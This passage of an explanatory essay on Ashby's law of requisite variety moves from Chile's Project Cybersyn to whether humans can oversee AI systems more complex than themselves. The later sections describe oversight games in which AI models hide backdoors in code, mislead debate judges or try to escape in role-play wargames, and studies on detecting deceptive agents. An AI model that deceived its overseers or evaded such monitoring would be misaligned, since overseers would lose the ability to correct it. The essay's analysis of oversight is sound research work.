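The notebook *Project Cybersyn* accepts that the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but finds no evidence that Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle was used, and suggests that telegrams would have worked too. It also notes that the strike ended in a political compromise, when Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet. Its judgment on the software is convincing, but its judgment on the principles seems too harsh, since factories that send each other fuel are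 adjusting to one another directly, as Beer recommended. Still, officials in an emergency might well have arranged that without having heard of him.

A second truck strike, in August 1973, was harder to deal with. The network could again locate trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the vehicles still running. The situation resembles the row in Ashby's 1958 table with no good outcome, where seeing the disturbance clearly does not help. Flores had concluded after the first strike that Cybersyn could not deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, Allende died, and the project ended.

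### Critics and replies

Chile's opposition called Cybersyn a form of surveillance that would increase the government's power. The criticism had some basis in the technical design, since every figure went to one computer in the capital. Beer replied that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He wanted workers to control the system and design the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than its workers. He also helped design controls for the operations room that did not require typing, so that workers could use the room.

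Most of this was never carried out. Espejo remembers engineers agreeing on indicators with both managers and workers, but according to the notebook, ordinary workers had little part in it. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina thinks critics who equated Beer's idea of control with authoritarianism were somewhat ill-informed. She also criticizes Beer for hoping to cut through bureaucracy with quick information without explaining how to keep the checks and balances that slow a government down and prevent abuse.

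Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, argues that the debate about freedom and the viable system model has lacked clarity and precision. He also concludes that Allende's leadership was not hostile to political freedom or democracy. He thus defends the people who used the model but leaves open how others might use it. A system of daily reports from every large factory would have been available to the military junta that took power in September 1973.

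Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, raised a related objection in a 1981 article, "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason". He argued that variety measures how many states a system can be in, but not what those states mean to people or whether the system's goals are worth pursuing. The objection also applies to Ashby's game, in which somebody has to tell R which letter to aim for. Beer had tried to build a political goal into Cybersyn by giving workers a say, but that goal came from his own convictions and Allende's programme, and could not have come from counting variety.

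A more basic difficulty is that people who use the law in management seldom measure variety. Beer held that an observer can calculate how much variety a system might generate without looking inside it. This works for a panel of ten lamps, which can show 1,024 patterns however it is wired. For a national economy, though, the count depends on which differences the observer decides to include.

The model itself leaves similar choices open. Espejo's team could not tell from *Brain of the Firm* whether a finance department was an autonomous unit, or whether quality control belonged to System One, Three or Four. They asked Beer many such questions in person. If two careful analysts can divide the same firm differently, they can also disagree about which part lacks variety.

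Espejo still considers the model Cybersyn's great contribution and thinks critics pay too much attention to the technology. Later projects separated the model from the technology. In the 1980s a team in Uruguay used the forecasting software to track indicators for the president's office, but Espejo found no sign that the model had shaped how the country was run. His corporate clients in Europe wanted help with their structure more than the software.

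### Why Chile did not test the law

Ashby's law is a theorem, so events in Chile could not confirm or refute it. The episode might have shown whether the law was a useful guide to running an economy, but only if someone had listed the disturbances, the available responses and the acceptable outcomes, and nobody seems to have done so. The figure of 2,000 messages a day measures traffic rather than variety. If half of the messages had reported the same blocked road, that half would have contained little variety.

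The result would have been hard to interpret even with such a list, because a government can fail with enough responses or succeed with few. Cybersyn was also never complete, ran for only eighteen months after its first results, and operated during a credit blockade and two national strikes.

### Davies's three options

Dan Davies wrote the essay *nice way and nasty way* in December 2026 as notes towards a "cybernetic theory of history". He sees three options for a controller when the system it controls becomes more complicated: become smarter, make the system simpler, or stop trying to control it in such detail.

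Davies starts from the looser version of the law, in which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls, but his options do not depend on that version. In terms of Ashby's inequality, becoming smarter gives the controller more responses, simplifying the system removes disturbances, and giving up detailed control means accepting a wider range of outcomes.

Davies thinks becoming smarter sounds best but may be impossible. Simplifying the system sounds stupid, but he thinks this is what happened in industrialisation. Giving up detailed control is unappealing, but he suspects that many people do it while claiming to become smarter, for instance by delegating to professional managers. Beer would have called that delegation a variety amplifier. Both descriptions can be right if the managers pursue the owner's goals, since the owner stops controlling the details while the firm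 gains people who can respond to them.

Davies adds that the law will operate whatever anyone chooses, so controller and system will come into balance in either "the nice way" or "the nasty way". He takes this from Beer's principle that varieties tend to become equal, which Ashby's theorem does not establish. When a controller has too few responses, outcomes vary more than intended, but this can continue indefinitely if the essential variables stay within their limits.

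## Can people regulate AI systems more complex than themselves?

Davies's problem of a controller facing a more complicated system also comes up in debates about AI. The controller there is an overseer, a person or group whose job is to check, correct or stop an AI system. Those who use Ashby's law to argue that overseers must eventually fail reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI system's actions affect things people care about, so its possible actions are disturbances.
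2. Its overseers are the regulator. They can respond by correcting it, refusing it permission or switching it off.
3. An advanced AI has far more possible actions than its overseers have responses.
4. The overseers therefore cannot keep the results within acceptable limits.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defended a very strong version of this conclusion. He collected impossibility results from thirteen fields, including cybernetics, and concluded that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thought anything short of complete safety would be inadequate. He also appealed to the good regulator theorem, arguing that people cannot build a model of such a system, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control".

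But the theorem lets a regulator treat many different states alike, so overseers might not need to model everything an AI could do. Yampolskiy also argued that a superintelligence would need an enormous range of responses to act safely in the real world, and that any limit would make that range too small. But an enormous range can still exclude some responses, just as the infinite set of even numbers excludes every odd number.

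Step 3 is hard to assess because capability is not the same as variety. A strong chess program that always plays the same move in a given position shows less variety there than a beginner who might play any of ten. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, what it can do, from its effective variety, what it will do. The paper applies this distinction to regulators, such as a heating system whose settings keep it from ever running at full power, but the distinction also applies to an AI whose actions are the disturbances.

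Suppose an AI could carry out any of 1,024 plans but chooses the same one 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the others. Its plans have 10 bits of variety but less than 0.2 bits of entropy. The low entropy is reassuring only if the rare plans do little harm. Entropy is an average, so it is a poor measure of the danger if one of those plans would be a disaster.

### Commands and vetoes

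Even if the AI uses all its variety, whether the overseer can regulate it depends on how the overseer's responses affect outcomes. Suppose an AI chooses among 1,024 plans for running a company's warehouses, and its overseer has four corrective commands, such as "spend less" and "deliver faster". Each command changes the outcome of whichever plan the AI has chosen. If no command gives two plans the same outcome, at least 1,024/4 = 256 outcomes remain, whichever commands the overseer chooses. If the company can accept only 16 outcomes, the argument from Ashby's law is sound.

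Suppose that the AI must ask permission and the overseer can refuse. Every refused plan has the outcome "not done", so a single response can give all 1,024 plans the same outcome. This breaks Ashby's rule against repeated outcomes, so the count no longer sets a limit. If 300 of the plans are good, the overseer can approve those and refuse the other 724 using only two responses, which would still be enough for a million plans.

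A veto can also fail because the overseer cannot tell good plans from bad ones. A verdict may carry only 1 bit and still take any amount of work to reach. "Does this program have a security flaw?" has two possible answers whether the program is ten lines long or ten million. Ashby's law limits how much a regulator can do with the information it has, but it does not measure how hard that information is to work out.

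The overseer also has to act in time. If an AI proposes 10,000 plans a day and each takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 833 hours of reviewing a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If the reviewers check plans only after the AI has carried them out, they become an error-controlled regulator and cannot prevent the damage from the first harmful plan.

The channel-capacity form of Ashby's law suits this problem better than a count of commands. People can absorb and send only so much information in a day, like Ashby's general with his ten signallers. If every decision in a growing AI system needs a separate human judgement, people will fall behind even if the AI is honest and seeks their guidance. But the number of such decisions may not grow with the system. The AI might refer only the most important ones to people, or people might explain what they want well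 enough at the start that few questions remain. Ashby's law does not determine which will happen, since that depends on how many situations need a different answer from people.

Refusing plans also has drawbacks. Suppose that 10 of the 1,024 plans are harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful plans but wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer will stop nine harmful plans, let one through, and refuse about 101 harmless ones. More than nine in ten refusals will be mistakes, and the company may press the reviewer to approve more. In some settings, such as when an AI is running a power grid during a storm, doing nothing may be as dangerous as carrying out a poor plan.

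### Can weaker judges supervise stronger models?

Experiments can test how well an overseer tells good plans from bad ones. Researchers study this under the name of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. They also estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model whose general ability was 400 points higher. Their calculation allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only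 73% of the time.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimates fell further for stronger models. Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time. The wargame is weak evidence about real escapes, because the models only described their actions and another model determined the outcomes.

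The same gap in ability had different effects in different games. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, extra ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. Because the design of the task made so much difference, a gap in complexity cannot by itself determine whether people can regulate an AI system.

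Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people as well as AI models. The people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each, and the participants chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, whether true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

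The participants had two possible answers before and after the debate, so they did better because the debate gave them more useful information, not because they had more responses available. More than two in five were still wrong, which would be far too many for a veto over dangerous actions. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than human judges. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. A company that replaced its human judges with weaker models could not assume that debate would help those models as it had helped people.

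### Do AI assistants amplify regulation?

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns the law into a test for companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The human team's variety, multiplied by the gain from its tools, must at least equal the agents' peak variety. In the warehouse example, four commands would need tools that multiplied them by 256. The test is too strict as a general rule, because an overseer with a veto might need no multiplication.

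Some practitioners have proposed that machines should absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. Like Beer's delegation and Ashby's amplified regulation, this depends on people being able to choose the right machine. The buyer of a mains stabiliser can check whether the voltage stays steady, but an overseer often has no comparable way to check an AI assistant's judgement that a plan is safe. If the overseer has to rely on that judgement, the problem of trusting one AI is replaced by the problem of trusting another.

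An AI critic can sometimes help a weak judge evaluate a stronger model's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed answers to programming and logic problems. Another copy of that model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five pairs of models tested, but the critic made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further argument added nothing measurable.

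The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs where it did not help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections rather than check them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense. Assistants amplify regulation when their claims are much easier to check than to find. For example, a critic can search a long program for an input that makes it fail, and the judge then has to check only that input.

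Software can sometimes do the checking. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they supervised grew larger. A system that added formal verification, in which software uses logic to test whether stated conditions hold, stayed above 90% accuracy for agents of every size tested. It performed well even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the agent had 72 billion. But somebody still has to state the right conditions, and the software does not check for harm outside them.

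These methods may have had little effect on everyday practice so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people better tools, or widen it by increasing the amount of oversight needed. Telukunta and colleagues describe one way the gap could widen: the more easily a company can deploy agents, the faster the interactions between them outgrow its capacity to oversee them. A company may also leave some of its capacity unused because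 oversight costs money or its managers are negligent. In Chin and colleagues' terms, its effective variety would then be lower than its intrinsic variety.

### Reviewers' loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at their work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their judgement through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gave them this practice. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing that an important clause is missing.

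There is some evidence for this in medicine. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and others, in which endoscopists who had regularly used AI detected fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, when working without it than they had before. This matters for oversight because overseers need skill of their own to notice when the AI is wrong. The study does not show that a doctor and an AI together do worse than a doctor alone.

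Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people trust a system too much because it is usually right. The World Economic Forum article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have found the mistake by checking. These pilots had not necessarily lost skill. The article recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, and that reviewers be required to show they can override the system. Practice should help preserve skill, but a skilled reviewer may still fail to check.

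Counting responses would not reveal either problem, because a reviewer who has stopped checking can still approve or refuse. In both cases, the verdicts carry less information about the plans. If a reviewer approves everything, the verdicts carry no information, and the AI's plans go ahead as they would with no reviewer.

### Audits and Article 14

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses Ashby's law to criticise companies that rely on a single audit of their AI agents, because an audit happens once while the agents keep choosing new courses of action. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which is right because a single audit can sometimes be enough. Yampolskiy accepts that someone can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its code. An audit might also confirm a lasting restriction on an agent, such as having no access to the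 company's bank account.

Continuous records do not solve the problem if they omit the relevant facts. In Janssen's example, one agent can read confidential documents about a business deal, and another can message the firm's traders. Both actions are allowed, but information from the documents must not reach the traders. A log that lists only the reading and the message cannot show whether this happened, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help. The log would need to record where the message's content came from and which sources were confidential. Janssen has designed an experiment with panels of experts to test the claim but has not yet reported results.

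Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand such a system, intervene and override it, and they must stay alert to automation bias. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Telukunta and colleagues say Article 14 applies from August 2026, but the EU had already postponed that date. Gardhouse and colleagues add that AI agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, and that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

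The power to override a system is a kind of veto, so Article 14 deals with the part of the problem that is easy under Ashby's law. As the World Economic Forum article points out, regulation can guarantee that someone can intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. Telukunta and colleagues argue that only designs with requisite variety can make the oversight real. But a design could pass their test and still fail because its reviewers cannot recognise a bad plan.

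### Controlling what people care about

Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people most need to be able to secure things such as food and shelter, and they may not need direct control over every AI system. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd, who can move a flock without controlling each sheep. The proposal fits Ashby's framework well because many different disturbances may leave the essential variables unharmed.

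People can also lose control of AI systems that are not superintelligent. The payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and the company cut back on hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna began to recruit people again. The number of conversations had been a poor measure of variety, since one set of answers could deal with many routine requests. The unusual cases needed different responses, and the company had lost some of the people who could provide them. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback.

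AI can also increase the variety that other institutions face. Chin and colleagues describe how mass-produced, low-quality papers overwhelmed the moderators of scientific archives. One large archive responded by refusing computer science surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In Beer's terms, this rule is an attenuator. It spares the moderators a lot of reading but also turns away some good papers.

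Reliance on a few AI suppliers creates another weakness, because organisations that use the same model may all make the same mistake. If they used different methods, one might succeed where the others failed. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025.

Protecting goals still requires overseeing the AI systems that those goals depend on. If an AI runs the food supply, people can secure the supply only if they have some way to correct or replace the AI. Chin and colleagues also accept that their approach would not help against a hypothetical AI that could completely undermine human oversight.
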